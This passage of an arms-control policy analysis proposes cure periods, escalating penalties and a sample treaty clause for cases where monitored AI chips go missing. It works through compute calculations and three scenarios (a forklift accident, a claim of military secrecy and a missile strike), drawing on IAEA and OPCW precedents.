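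The MIRI draft would make matters worse by sharing unfiltered inspection data with the United States and China. If either attacked the other's data centres, the victim would have to send the attacker a list of its surviving chips, which no government would do during a war. After an attack, the inspectorate should therefore be able to share the number and condition of the chips but withhold their locations.

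The host should also be able to demand that:

- no inspector comes from the attacking state or its military allies
- inspectors read plans and location records on site, and take away only the serial numbers and the results of their checks
- nobody publishes the date or route of a visit until the team has left

These safeguards still require the host to trust the inspectorate, which spies may have penetrated. For the most sensitive locations, the host could instead commit to a list that nobody else can read yet. It would record the serial number and location of every chip, add a long random number, and run the file through a standard program that produces a short digital fingerprint called a hash. The inspectorate would receive only the hash. Changing one character of the file would change the hash, so the host could not alter the list later without being detected. The random number would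 stop an enemy who obtained the hash from guessing likely locations and checking them against it.

When the danger passed, the host would hand over the file, and the inspectors would check it against the hash and visit the sites. The method cannot show that the list was true when written, and the hidden chips could be used for forbidden training in the meantime. But it would commit the host to an account within days of the attack, while memories were fresh and before anyone had time to work out which version suited them best.

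## Cure periods and what happens when they expire

A cure period gives the host a fixed time to correct a failure, with further consequences if it doesn't. The IAEA Board's June 2026 resolution on Iran had no such deadline. The Board told Iran to provide information about its uranium, and access to it, "without delay", and called this "essential and urgent". It asked Grossi to report to the next regular session and said that it would "stand ready to take further action". Because the resolution set no date for Iran to comply, Iran could delay until the Board decided to act.

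For chips, a drafter can estimate how long the cure period should be, because the harm that missing chips can do grows at a known daily rate.

### What a host can put right

Monitoring is the easiest thing to repair. The host can help inspectors fit a new seal and camera within a day or two, although these cover only the period after installation.

The host can also account for missing chips in the ways listed earlier, but a host that has really lost two chips may never be able to do so and needs another way to close the case. One option is to surrender two equivalent chips, which the MIRI draft already lets the council require after a violation. The draft also lists the verified surrender of chips among the events that end a military strike or other "Protective Action".

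Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, surrendering two chips would cost the host about $62,500, which seems a fair penalty for carelessness. Surrendering 512 would cost $16 million, which a government that wanted a secret training cluster might gladly pay. Surrender should therefore close only small losses, perhaps up to 16 H100-equivalents a year, since the MIRI draft already lets owners keep that many chips unmonitored.

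Nothing can cure computation that has already happened. If the 512 chips left the bay for nine days and trained a model, returning them does not undo the training. The host could hand over the model and the training logs, but inspectors can't confirm that nobody kept a copy of the model file. The agreement can still reward a host for disclosing the run, but its main protection is a cure period short enough that the chips can't do much more computation.

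### The longest safe period

The upper limit is the time the missing chips need to reach a forbidden amount of computation, minus the days already lost:

*longest cure period = limit ÷ (missing chips × daily output of one chip) − days since the last good record*

At the two rates used earlier, 512 chips would take 57 or 23 days to reach the level at which the MIRI draft bans all training. Nine days had passed when inspectors found the broken seal, which leaves 48 or 14 days. If the inspectors had arrived five days after the gap ended, 43 or 9 days would remain.

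For the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, the same calculation gives a negative result, because the chips could have passed the limit before anyone checked the seal. No cure period can prevent that, but fast detection might. If a daily check finds the failure within a day and the host reports it within 12 hours, about four days remain before the chips could reach the limit at the lower rate, and less than one day at the higher rate.

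The number of missing chips matters as much as the number of days. The times in this table are calculated from the same rates. Each pair gives the time at the lower rate and then at the higher rate, before subtracting any days already lost.

| Missing H100-equivalents | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 183 or 73 days | 5 or 2 years |
| 100 | 29 or 12 days | 293 or 117 days |
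| 512 | 5.7 or 2.3 days | 57 or 23 days |
| 2,048 | 1.4 or 0.6 days | 14 or 5.7 days |

A single cure period for every custody break would be far too strict for a host missing 16 chips or far too generous for one missing 2,048. The agreement should state the formula, or at least a scale based on it.

The formula can overestimate the safe time, because the missing chips may join other undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If a host had 512 undeclared chips waiting in a warehouse, the missing 512 would double its secret cluster, and the safe period after a nine-day gap would fall to about 20 days at the lower rate and two days at the higher.

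It can also underestimate the time, since a thief has to install the chips before using them. These errors are in opposite directions, and nobody can say in advance which is larger. A cautious drafter would use the higher rate, which gives 14 days for the bay in the example.

### How long an honest host needs

The lower limit is the time an innocent host needs to trace its chips, and the figures here are estimates. Inspectors should be in the bay after about a day. The recount takes one team 43 working hours, which is a little over five ordinary working days, or two days if teams work around the clock. The host doesn't know which serial numbers to look for until the recount is finished. Its staff might then need a week to search the other bays, the repair workshop and the scrap records. If a chip has gone back to its manufacturer abroad, it could take another week for the firm to find it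 and an inspector to examine it. The total is 17 to 20 days.

The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice of transfers, so a host that found its chips in a workshop on day 10 could not move them back until day 24. Inspectors should instead check and seal the chips where they are.

An honest host may need 17 to 20 days, while the cautious upper limit for 512 chips is 14 days. A single deadline would therefore be either too short to be fair to an honest host or too long to be safe.

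### Separate clocks for access and accounting

Separating the tasks in the agreement eases the conflict, because a host can do the most urgent ones fastest. It can open a door, hand over a log and allow a new camera in hours, while tracing a chip through a repair firm's records takes weeks.

When access has no deadline of its own, a state can delay it for months, as Iran did in 2003. In *IAEA Safeguards: Dealing Preventively with Non-Compliance* (2008), Goldschmidt recounts that IAEA officials asked in February 2003 to see a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company, where they suspected uranium enrichment. Iran declined. In March it opened part of the site but said it had no keys to one of the buildings. It allowed full access in May and environmental sampling in August, and by then it had altered the premises considerably. The agency waited even longer for a copy of one document, a handwritten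 page about a 1987 offer of enrichment technology, which Iran showed it in January 2005 but did not provide a copy of until October 2007.

Under the access clock, the host of a declared chip store could have 27 hours to admit inspectors, the same limit that applies to most declared chemical sites, and 48 hours to let them restore monitoring. The clock should not be extended, except by the pauses already described for a host under attack.

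When 512 chips are in doubt, the host would have 14 days from discovery to account for them. It could get more time for any chip it has located by then, provided an inspector has seen and sealed the chip, since a sealed chip is not training anything. This would give an honest host most of what it needs, because it spends much of the last week reaching chips it has already found. The extension would not cover chips still unlocated on day 14, which are the dangerous ones.

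The inspectorate should grant extensions, rather than the council, because it knows whether the chip is under seal. If the inspectors are slow, the delay should not count toward the host's penalties, even though the missing chips will keep computing during that time.

A cure period sets when the host's penalties begin, but it does not slow a hidden cluster. The inspectorate should therefore start looking for the missing chips on the first day instead of waiting to see whether the host finds them. The cure period also should not delay switching off an equal number of chips, because that is a safeguard rather than a penalty.

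A host could also abuse the cure period by using it repeatedly. Suppose the same 512 chips disappear for nine days every two months, and each time the host returns them and repairs the camera within the deadline. After six gaps, the chips could have done about 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP at the lower rate, just under the threshold for the ban on all training. At the higher rate, they would pass that threshold during the third gap. Whoever runs the chips can save a partly trained model and resume later, so the days the chips were missing in earlier gaps should count against the host's next cure period for at least a year.

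### Deadlines in arms control

Arms control bodies have given governments anything from a few weeks to no fixed time at all.

| Case | Time allowed | What started it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 34 days, after a short extension | IAEA Board's backing for a special inspection | Findings and a report to the Security Council |
| Syria, 2020 | 90 days | OPCW council decision of 9 July | A compliance report, with any penalty left to further votes |
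| Iran, 2005 to 2006 | No fixed time | IAEA Board finding of 24 September 2005 | Board decision to report Iran, after 133 days |
| Iran, 2025 to 2026 | No fixed time | IAEA Board finding of 12 June 2025 | Board decision to report Iran, after 454 days |

Syria's deadline is the clearest of these. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council condemned Syria over chemical attacks in 2017 and gave it 90 days to "redress the situation". According to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, 29 members voted in favour, 3 voted against and 9 abstained. The council also gave the Director-General 100 days to tell all member states whether Syria had done what it asked, and a chip agreement should include a similar reporting deadline. The OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) is dated 14 October, which was day 97.

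There was no fixed date for acting against Syria if it missed its deadline. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Rebukes Syria's Chemical Weapons Program* explained that the council could recommend that member states vote to restrict or suspend Syria's rights under the convention, and that the matter could eventually go to the UN. The Director-General's October report was for a council session the following March. China had meanwhile attacked the basis of the deadline, with a senior Chinese arms control official calling the July decision "politically motivated", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*.

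Ninety days would also be much too long for the chips in the example. In that time, 512 of them could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP even at the lower rate, well over the limit at which the MIRI draft bans all training.

Goldschmidt points out that the IAEA's Statute sets no deadline for the Board's report to the Security Council. The Board delayed its report in both Iranian cases, the second time by about 15 months. In the first case, about 15 months passed between the Board's finding and the Security Council's first sanctions resolution, in December 2006.

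Waiting has some merit, because a report that the Board has not yet sent gives the state a reason to cooperate. The Board was still calling for a diplomatic solution in June 2026. Goldschmidt thinks waiting turned compliance into a bargaining chip. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), he judged that three crucial years had been lost before a binding resolution, "making the situation practically irreversible". Iran had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz in 2003. The delay gave it time to build one, though we cannot know whether an earlier report would have stopped it.

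Libya is the best example of a successful cure. It agreed to give up its weapons programmes and cooperated with inspectors. In March 2004 the Board still reported Libya's non-compliance to the Security Council, but "for information purposes only", and praised what Libya had done. The Security Council never adopted a resolution in response. A chip council could likewise record a breach and note in the same document that the host had remedied it.

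### Why governments let deadlines pass

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained much of this in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". He had already argued in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. The study considered four kinds of consequence: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the earlier balance, and measures that go further.

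Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises why he also doubted that the injured country would punish the violator. Its leaders may care more about other policies than about an evasion they can no longer prevent. A government planning to cheat can also count on their reluctance to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, which punishment requires and which Iklé called a "double sacrifice".

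Iklé wrote when most arms control concerned two superpowers. Roberts added that in a treaty with many members, most may not feel threatened by a particular violation. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's breaches, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Roberts also suspected that some governments found it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it. Penalties can work if governments are prepared to impose them. Roberts reported that Robert Gallucci, the American who negotiated with North Korea, said sanctions played an instrumental part in changing its leaders' minds.

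A chip council would face all of these temptations on the day a cure period expired. One member might be in the middle of trade talks with the host. Another might rent computing power from it. Granting another 30 days would do them no harm that week, and they could cite a technical dispute about two serial numbers as a respectable reason.

Iklé's distinction between restoring the balance and punishing the violator also affects how large the consequences should be. A violator that only has to give back what it took breaks even when inspectors catch it and gains when they don't. If inspectors catch half of all diversions, cheating loses on average only if the penalty, on top of giving back the gain, is worth more than the gain. If they catch one in five, the penalty must be worth more than four times the gain. A one-for-one switch-off restores the balance at best, so the agreement needs a larger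 penalty once the accounting deadline has passed.

### Penalties that start without a vote

If the agreement fixes the penalties in advance and starts them automatically, no government has to choose between protecting its trade talks and enforcing the treaty. The main question is then what happens if the council does nothing.

In the MIRI draft, inaction usually helps the host. The inspectorate's Director-General can tighten the limits on computation immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A host on the council could withhold its approval.

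UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 under the opposite rule, known as snapback. They returned because the Security Council did not adopt a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block them. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly go ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop them.

Snapback also shows that an automatic penalty can lead a country to suspend cooperation, since Iran gave the returning sanctions as its reason for suspending the Cairo arrangement. An automatic penalty makes no allowance for a half-finished cure. The first penalties for missing chips should therefore be mild enough that a host still gains by cooperating, and they should shrink as the host accounts for more chips.

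Goldschmidt has proposed a more elaborate system for nuclear cases. In his 2008 study, he drafted a standing Security Council resolution that would apply to any state the IAEA reported for non-compliance. It has three stages:

1. The state must give inspectors wider access to places, people and documents. The IAEA reports within 60 days on whether it has done so.
2. If the report is unsatisfactory, the state must suspend uranium enrichment and other sensitive nuclear work. The IAEA reports again within 60 days.
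3. If the state has still not complied, every other country must stop military cooperation with it.

Because the resolution would not name any country, governments could agree to it before they knew whose ally it would hurt. Goldschmidt thinks the IAEA Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003, rather than February 2006, if such a resolution had existed.

These measures are less automatic than the description in New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"*, which calls them "essentially automatic". At each stage, the draft requires the Security Council to adopt a further resolution, which any permanent member could veto. A veto that broke an earlier promise would embarrass that member, but the promise could not prevent it. A chip agreement should put the penalties in the treaty itself, so that they apply without a further vote. It would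 also need shorter deadlines, since someone could use 512 missing chips to complete a forbidden training run before Goldschmidt's first 60-day report was due.

Technology might eventually enforce the deadline. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals in which states jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt the others' work by withholding its key. If the missing chips needed such a key, withholding it would be the only penalty that could disable them wherever they were. The same system would also let a rival shut down an innocent host's data centres out of spite. Finke assumes that no such system exists and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

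### Two vetoes in a council of two

On a council made up of the United States and China, the host will block any penalty that needs a vote to begin. Automatic penalties solve that problem, but if ending one takes a vote, the rival can keep it in place for years after the host has found every chip. A government that foresees this will not join, or will see little point in curing anything.

The start and end of the accounting penalty should therefore depend on facts that the inspectorate certifies. The penalty would start if the deadline passed and the inspectorate's list still showed missing chips, and it would stop when the list was empty. The council could change this only if both members agreed. The treaty would have to prevent either member from vetoing the certificates that start and end the penalty.

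This gives the inspectorate a lot of power, and the host will worry that the inspectorate's officials are biased or mistaken. An arbitrator could review a certificate within a week or so while the switch-off continues. If the arbitrator finds for the host, the inspectorate should extend the deadline by the time lost.

### Consequences in steps

The consequences should start small and grow. The steps and times in this table are drafting suggestions for a break involving 512 chips.

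| When it starts | Consequence | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The recount lists chips as missing | The host switches off an equal number elsewhere | The host accounts for the chips |
| The access deadline passes | The switch-off covers every unchecked chip, and the inspectorate presumes denial of new chip purchases | Inspectors complete the recount |
| The accounting deadline passes | The host switches off two chips for each missing one and pays for extra monitoring | The host accounts for the chips, or surrenders others if few are missing |
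| Another 30 days pass | A working data centre named in advance shuts down, and the council considers sanctions | The inspectorate certifies that the earlier steps are complete |

The last step would be absurd for two lost chips, so it should apply only when more than 16 are missing. The steps should come sooner for larger losses. If all 2,048 chips vanished during a nine-day gap, the safe period would already have run out at the higher rate, and the accounting penalty should start with the recount.

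Koopmanschap and Barten treat the complete shutdown of a monitored facility as a reliable last resort, because the operator can cut the power to all of its chips from a single point. But the shutdown puts pressure on the host without directly affecting the missing chips, since it reaches only those that inspectors can already see. It also requires the host to cooperate, or at least to be unwilling to let inspectors see it restart the power.

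The expiry of a cure period should not move the parties closer to war. The MIRI draft says that, outside emergencies, measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come before any Protective Action. The agreement should also state that a missed deadline is not in itself credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence.

A host may try to avoid the later steps by withdrawing from the agreement, as North Korea did from the NPT. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a leading AI data centre. He wants to give members time to respond if an outsider catches up, not to stop a member from leaving to escape a penalty. For a custody break, the important rule is that both clocks and all penalties keep running during the notice period. In four months,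 even at the lower rate, 512 missing chips could do twice the amount of computation at which the MIRI draft bans all training.

### Restoring the host's status

Drafters can easily make it too hard for a state to return to good standing. Goldschmidt's study contains two tests for ending his special inspections. His draft Security Council resolution would continue them until the IAEA concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The attached inspection protocol would end them once the Board confirmed that the state had resolved the issues that led to them and any others that arose in the meantime.

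The second test suits chips much better. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as clusters get smaller. A host that had lost two chips might wait forever if inspectors first had to rule out every secret cluster in the country.

The switch-off and the limits on purchases should end the same day the inspectorate certifies that every chip is accounted for. The extra cameras could stay for a year, since a site that has failed once may fail again. If a host finds its chips on day 40, the missed deadline should be recorded, but the penalties should still end. Otherwise the host would have no reason to keep looking after day 14.

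The record should also keep the facts that no cure can change, which for the bay in the example are the length of the gap and how much the 512 chips could have computed during it. If no further gap occurs within a year, the nine-day gap should no longer shorten the host's next cure period. The inspectorate should reopen the case only if new evidence appears, such as a model that must have been trained during the gap.

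## A sample clause applied to three breaks

The illustrative clause below puts the preceding suggestions into treaty form. No government has proposed it. Day 0 is the day the host or the inspectorate actually discovers the break. The lower and higher rates are those used earlier, 1.75 × 10²² and 4.4 × 10²² FLOP a day for 512 chips.

### The clause

1. *Reporting.* The operator checks every seal and camera feed daily. It tells the host about a broken seal, failed camera or missing chip within 1 hour of discovery. The host notifies the inspectorate within 12 hours of discovery and sends a full report within 3 days. For this paragraph, discovery of a visible failure occurs no later than the next daily check. A late report is a breach, whatever the recount shows.
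2. *Freeze.* Until the inspectorate closes the case, nobody moves, repairs or discards the chips, seals, cameras or logs of the affected bay, except to prevent harm or with the inspectorate's agreement. The host records everything that leaves the site. It may fit a temporary camera and seal under remote supervision.
3. *Re-verification.* If a break leaves the location or identity of chips uncertain, inspectors recount the bay without a vote. They come from a list that the host has already approved, and reach the country within 24 hours of the inspectorate's learning of the break. The host admits them within 27 hours of their arrival, or of their request if they are already there, and lets them restore monitoring within 48 hours. Within 3 days of entering, they list each chip as matched, missing or doubtful. After three breaks at a site in a year, the host pays for a second set of cameras.
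4. *Duty to account.* The host must show, as more likely than not, where each missing chip is or what became of it. Until then it keeps an equal number of working chips elsewhere switched off. A chip still doubtful at the deadline in paragraph 7 counts as missing.
5. *Refusal.* The host has refused if inspectors lack the access in paragraph 3 at the deadline, for a reason within the host's control. Refusal is a breach. Until the recount is complete, the host switches off one working chip for each unchecked chip, and the inspectorate presumes denial of its chip purchases. The council may infer that chips have left the bay only if the host also refuses managed access that would let inspectors check every chip.
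6. *Excuse.* An event outside a party's control suspends each duty that it prevents, for 7 days at a time, if that party proves the event and its effect. Time for a suspended duty restarts afterwards. After an attack, switch-offs wait until the host refuses an offer of safe access, but no longer than 30 days after attacks on its territory end. If the inspectorate's own equipment failed, the inspectorate must explain why, and the host does not answer for the lost record. A state that caused a break may not vote on its consequences or use the gap as evidence against the host.
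7. *Cure.* The host has 14 days from discovery to account for missing chips, or 60 days if 16 or fewer are missing. The period ends sooner if the chips could by then have done 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ if 16 or fewer are missing. The inspectorate calculates this to the nearest day at the higher rate, and includes gaps at the same site in the past year. It extends the time for any chip it has sealed. After the deadline, the host switches off two working chips for each missing one and pays for extra monitoring. After another 30 days, if more than 16 chips are missing, a data centre named in advance shuts down and the council considers sanctions. A host may surrender equivalent chips for up to 16 missing ones a year. These penalties end when the inspectorate certifies that no chip is outstanding.
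8. *Finding.* The inspectorate certifies, without a vote, which chips it cannot verify and for which dates. The host has 48 hours to comment on a draft, and an arbitrator may review the certificate within 7 days. The council decides separately whether the host broke a duty. It may find diversion only if the accuser proves it beyond reasonable doubt, and neither a refusal nor a failure to account is enough alone.

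Paragraph 8 separates the certificate from the decision on breach because people easily confuse them. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) called a common understanding of "diversion" and "non-compliance" essential in nuclear safeguards practice.

| Deadline | Why this number |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, then 12 hours, to report | The host can check for a pulled plug but cannot complete a large training run. |
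| 3 days for the full report | Staff can collect logs while the inspectors count. |
| 24 hours for inspectors to arrive | Without a limit, the inspectorate could keep a bay closed by delaying. |
| 27 hours to admit them | Most declared chemical weapons sites already work to this limit. |
| 48 hours to restore monitoring | Fitting a seal and camera takes a day or two. |
| 3 days for the list | Teams working in shifts need about two days for 512 chips, which leaves one for disputed serial numbers. |
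| 7-day suspensions | The host has to describe a specific danger every week. |
| 30 days' delay in switch-offs after attacks end | A host at peace should not need longer to let inspectors in. |
| 14 days to account | This is the longest safe period for 512 chips at the higher rate after a nine-day gap. |
| 60 days for 16 chips or fewer | Sixteen chips need 73 days to reach the post-training limit at the higher rate. |
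| 30 more days before a shutdown | A working data centre is expensive to close, so the host gets one last month to find its chips. |
| 48 hours to comment, 7 days for review | The host can correct mistakes without postponing the penalties for long. |

The drop from 60 days to 14 when a 17th chip goes missing is crude. A sliding scale would be fairer, but operators would find it harder to follow.

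### A forklift breaks the seal

At 10:00 on day 0, a forklift driver reverses into the door of a bay, snaps the seal and knocks down the only camera covering the bay. The operator calls the ministry at 10:30, and the ministry notifies the inspectorate at noon. By 14:00, staff have fitted a temporary camera and seal while an inspector watches by video. They leave the broken camera and seal where they fell.

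Inspectors land on day 1 and enter the bay that afternoon. On day 3 they list all 512 chips as matched, and the inspectorate lifts the freeze.

The temporary camera helped the host by limiting the unmonitored period to four hours. In that time, 512 chips could have done at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP at the higher rate, which is below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. If the bay had stayed unmonitored until the inspectors arrived, that maximum would have been several times higher.

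The clause doesn't specify who pays for the recount. Under the IAEA's INFCIRC/153, the agency bears the cost of any additional measurement its inspectors request. A chip agreement should do the same, at least for a site's first break, because an operator that expects a bill for reporting a broken seal has a reason to hide the break.

### The host cites military secrecy

On day 0, inspectors on a routine visit find the broken seal and the nine missing days of footage. The host had skipped its daily checks, so under paragraph 1 its report is already more than a week late. When the inspectors ask to open the bay, officials reply that it also holds equipment from a military project.

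The access deadline passes on day 1. Secrecy is a reason within the host's control, so the missed deadline counts as a refusal, and the host must switch off 512 working chips in other buildings. On day 3 it accepts managed access. Its staff cover the military equipment and carry the chip racks past a camera to an empty room, where inspectors read every serial number. In exceptional cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a host admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of a site. The host uses a similar arrangement to let one inspector check that no racks remain behind the covers.

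On day 6 the inspectors list 448 chips as matched and 64 as missing. The number of chips the host must switch off falls from 512 to 64, and the presumption against new purchases ends. The host finds nothing by day 14, so it must switch off 128. If it has still found nothing on day 44, the named data centre shuts down.

At the lower rate, the 64 chips could do about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. They would pass 10²² in under five days, well within the original gap. They would pass 10²³ in about 46 days, which is day 37 of the count because the count began nine days late. At the higher rate, they would pass 10²³ on about day 9 of the count. So the heaviest penalty could arrive a week or more after the chips had done enough computation to break the post-training ban.

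If the host now says that the army has the 64 chips, it still has to produce them. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. A host that had arranged this before the seal broke could point to a record. If the host first mentions the army on day 10, it needs to show an inspector the chips.

### A strike destroys the bay

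In the last version, another state's missile destroys the bay on the night of day 0. A copy of the footage, stored in another city, shows the racks in place until the impact. The host reports by satellite phone within 12 hours that 512 chips were inside and that it does not know how many survived. The danger suspends the inspectors' visit for seven days, and for another seven when the host points to preparations for a second strike. Attacks end on day 12, and the inspectors enter on day 15.

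The host needs to prove that the strike happened and that it prevented access. The attacker's own statement may help, because the MIRI draft requires a state that takes a Protective Action to publicly identify the assets it targeted as soon as security permits. INFCIRC/153 requires the Director General to report each special arrangement to the Board when unusual circumstances limit inspectors' access. The inspectorate should likewise report every seven-day pause to the council, as a check on their use.

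Searching rubble takes longer than counting racks, so paragraph 6 also suspends the inspectors' three-day limit. On day 24 the inspectors list 340 chips as matched by serial number, many of them in pieces. They list 130 circuit boards whose markings have burned away as doubtful, and they have found no trace of the other 42 chips.

The host has until day 28 to account for these 172. If its guards recorded every vehicle that left the ruins, the footage and the exit log make it more likely than not that the chips burned. If nobody watched the exits for two weeks, the 130 boards are still good evidence, but someone might have dug out the other 42.

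Applied strictly, the MIRI draft's rule that broken chips count as working could leave the host accountable for chips that have burned to ash. INFCIRC/153 has a better rule: safeguards on material end once the agency determines that it has become "practicably irrecoverable". A chip inspectorate needs the same power. The MIRI draft's ban on salvaging parts without permission should still apply, because a host that strips the wreckage for components destroys evidence it needs to prove the loss.

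Paragraph 6 postpones any switch-off until day 42. The risk is that the 42 chips survived and ran from the first night, in which case they could have done 6 × 10²² FLOP by then at the lower rate or 1.5 × 10²³ at the higher.

### What the council may find

In all three versions, anyone who alleges diversion has to prove it. The other burdens and the possible findings differ.

| | Forklift | Military secrecy | Strike |
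|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate must show | The seal and camera failed | The seal was broken, footage is missing and the access deadline passed | Monitoring ended, and some chips remain unmatched |
| Host must show | The chips are there, by opening the bay | What became of 64 chips | The strike, the duties it prevented and what became of 172 chips |
| Inspectorate may certify | Four hours without monitoring | Nine days without monitoring, and 64 chips it cannot verify | Any chips whose fate remains unclear |
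| Council may find | No breach | A late report, a refusal lasting about two days and a failure to account for 64 chips | No breach, or a failure to account for particular chips |
| Council may not find | That an accident is a breach | That the missing chips trained a model, or that the refusal shows they left | That the host refused access during the suspensions, or that incomplete debris proves diversion |

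In the military case, another state can still make an accusation later. If it produces a power bill from an undeclared building that matches the consumption of eight servers, it can cite the failure to account for 64 chips as supporting evidence.

### Testing the clause against misuse

A host could cause one small break after another and cure each in time. Paragraph 7 counts earlier gaps at the same site, so if 16 chips go missing for ten days at a time, the seventh gap leaves only three days to account for them. After the third break, paragraph 3 makes the host pay for more cameras. But neither rule helps much if the chips are back before the inspectors arrive, because the recount will find nothing missing. A host that uses every hour the clause allows has 63 hours between discovery and access. In that time, 512 chips could do 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at the higher rate if they were already installed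 somewhere else. Moving the chips takes time and the exit record might show the move, but the clause can't rule out this kind of use.

A host could also avoid the count of earlier gaps by rotating the breaks among sites. Counting every gap in the country would prevent that, but it would punish a host with 200 data centres for ordinary bad luck. Some hosts will have repeated failures because their regulators are poor. The international funding and technical support proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would help them more than making them pay for cameras.

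Stalling is harder under the clause than under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* explains that the IAEA first had to ask Iran for clarification. If that failed and the IAEA requested access, the two sides had 14 days to agree, and then a commission of the deal's members had a week to consider the dispute. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections*, Iran then had three days to carry out the commission's decision, which did not have to grant access, and if Iran resisted, dispute resolution could take up to 30 more days. The total is up to 54 days, not counting the clarification. With the nine days already lost, 512 chips could exceed the limit above which all training is banned, even at the lower rate.

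The commission at least had to meet within three days on urgent matters, according to *Joint Commission*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The sample clause has no meeting or clarification stage in paragraph 3, and paragraph 5 treats a missed deadline as a refusal, whatever explanation the host gives. The approved list of inspectors removes another source of delay, since INFCIRC/153 gives a state 30 days to accept or reject each proposed inspector.

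A host can still admit the inspectors promptly and then stall over the missing chips, saying each week that it is waiting for a repair firm. Paragraph 7 increases the penalty after 14 days, but switching off 128 chips matters little to a country that owns 100,000. The shutdown on day 44 is meant to be a heavier penalty, but its effect depends on which data centre the parties named.

If the inspectorate's camera failed, paragraph 6 requires the inspectorate to explain the failure and clears the host of blame for the lost footage. Paragraph 4 still requires the host to account for its chips. Freezing a working bay for a week may be expensive for an innocent operator. INFCIRC/153 reimburses a state's extraordinary expenses only if the agency agreed to do so in advance, and leaves claims for damage to international law. A chip agreement should instead set a daily rate of compensation. The inspectorate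 would also be investigating itself. An arbitrator can review its certificate under paragraph 8, but would have to rely on maintenance records that the inspectorate wrote.

A rival might break seals to get inspectors into a competitor's building. It would gain fairly little, because paragraph 3 limits the recount to one bay and the host has approved the inspectors. Paragraph 6 bars a state that caused the break from voting on it. The agreement should also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

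Punishing the rival is harder. After a challenge inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the Executive Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for the inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. An automatic recount has no requesting state, so no state can be charged unless someone proves who cut the cable. A host could ask for a review if its sites had far more breaks than others, as INFCIRC/153 lets a state ask for consultations when inspections concentrate unduly on particular facilities. The review might reveal a pattern, but it would not stop the recounts.

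### Halving or doubling the cure period

The forklift case has the same outcome with a cure period of 7, 14 or 28 days, because the inspectors match every chip by day 3. In the strike case, a 7-day period would move the deadline from day 28 to day 21, and a 28-day period would move it to day 42. Day 21 is before the list of day 24, so halving the period would be unfair to the host unless it ran from the list. Day 42 is when the delay in switch-offs ends.

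The military case changes the most. The table gives the computation that missing chips could have done by each deadline, counting the nine days before discovery, first at the lower rate and then at the higher. The figures for 512 chips are for the case where the whole bay is missing.

| Cure period | 64 missing chips | 512 missing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 × 10²² or 8.7 × 10²² FLOP | 2.8 × 10²³ or 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
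| 14 days | 5.0 × 10²² or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²³ or 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 28 days | 8.1 × 10²² or 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.5 × 10²³ or 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Under a 7-day rule, the 64 chips stay below the post-training limit even at the higher rate, but the host gets the list on day 6 and has only one day to search. An honest host that needed 19 days would face the doubled switch-off for 12 days under this rule, or for five days under the 14-day rule. A 28-day rule would spare that host the doubling, but it would let 512 chips running at the higher rate go well past the threshold for the ban on all training.

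Governments have given each other longer cure periods. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to "full and verifiable compliance" with a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, according to Trust & Verify (2018), an arms control newsletter. If 60 days were added to the nine already lost, even 64 chips could exceed the post-training limit at the lower rate.

A deadline that is too short does modest harm to an honest host at first, since the host loses the use of 64 more chips for a week or two, but the later shutdown does more. Halving the cure period would move the shutdown from day 44 to day 37, about when the 64 missing chips would pass the post-training limit at the lower rate. Doubling the period would delay the shutdown to day 58. If drafters want to protect honest hosts without allowing more time for the missing chips to be used, they could keep the first deadline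 at 14 days and shorten the 30 days that follow it.
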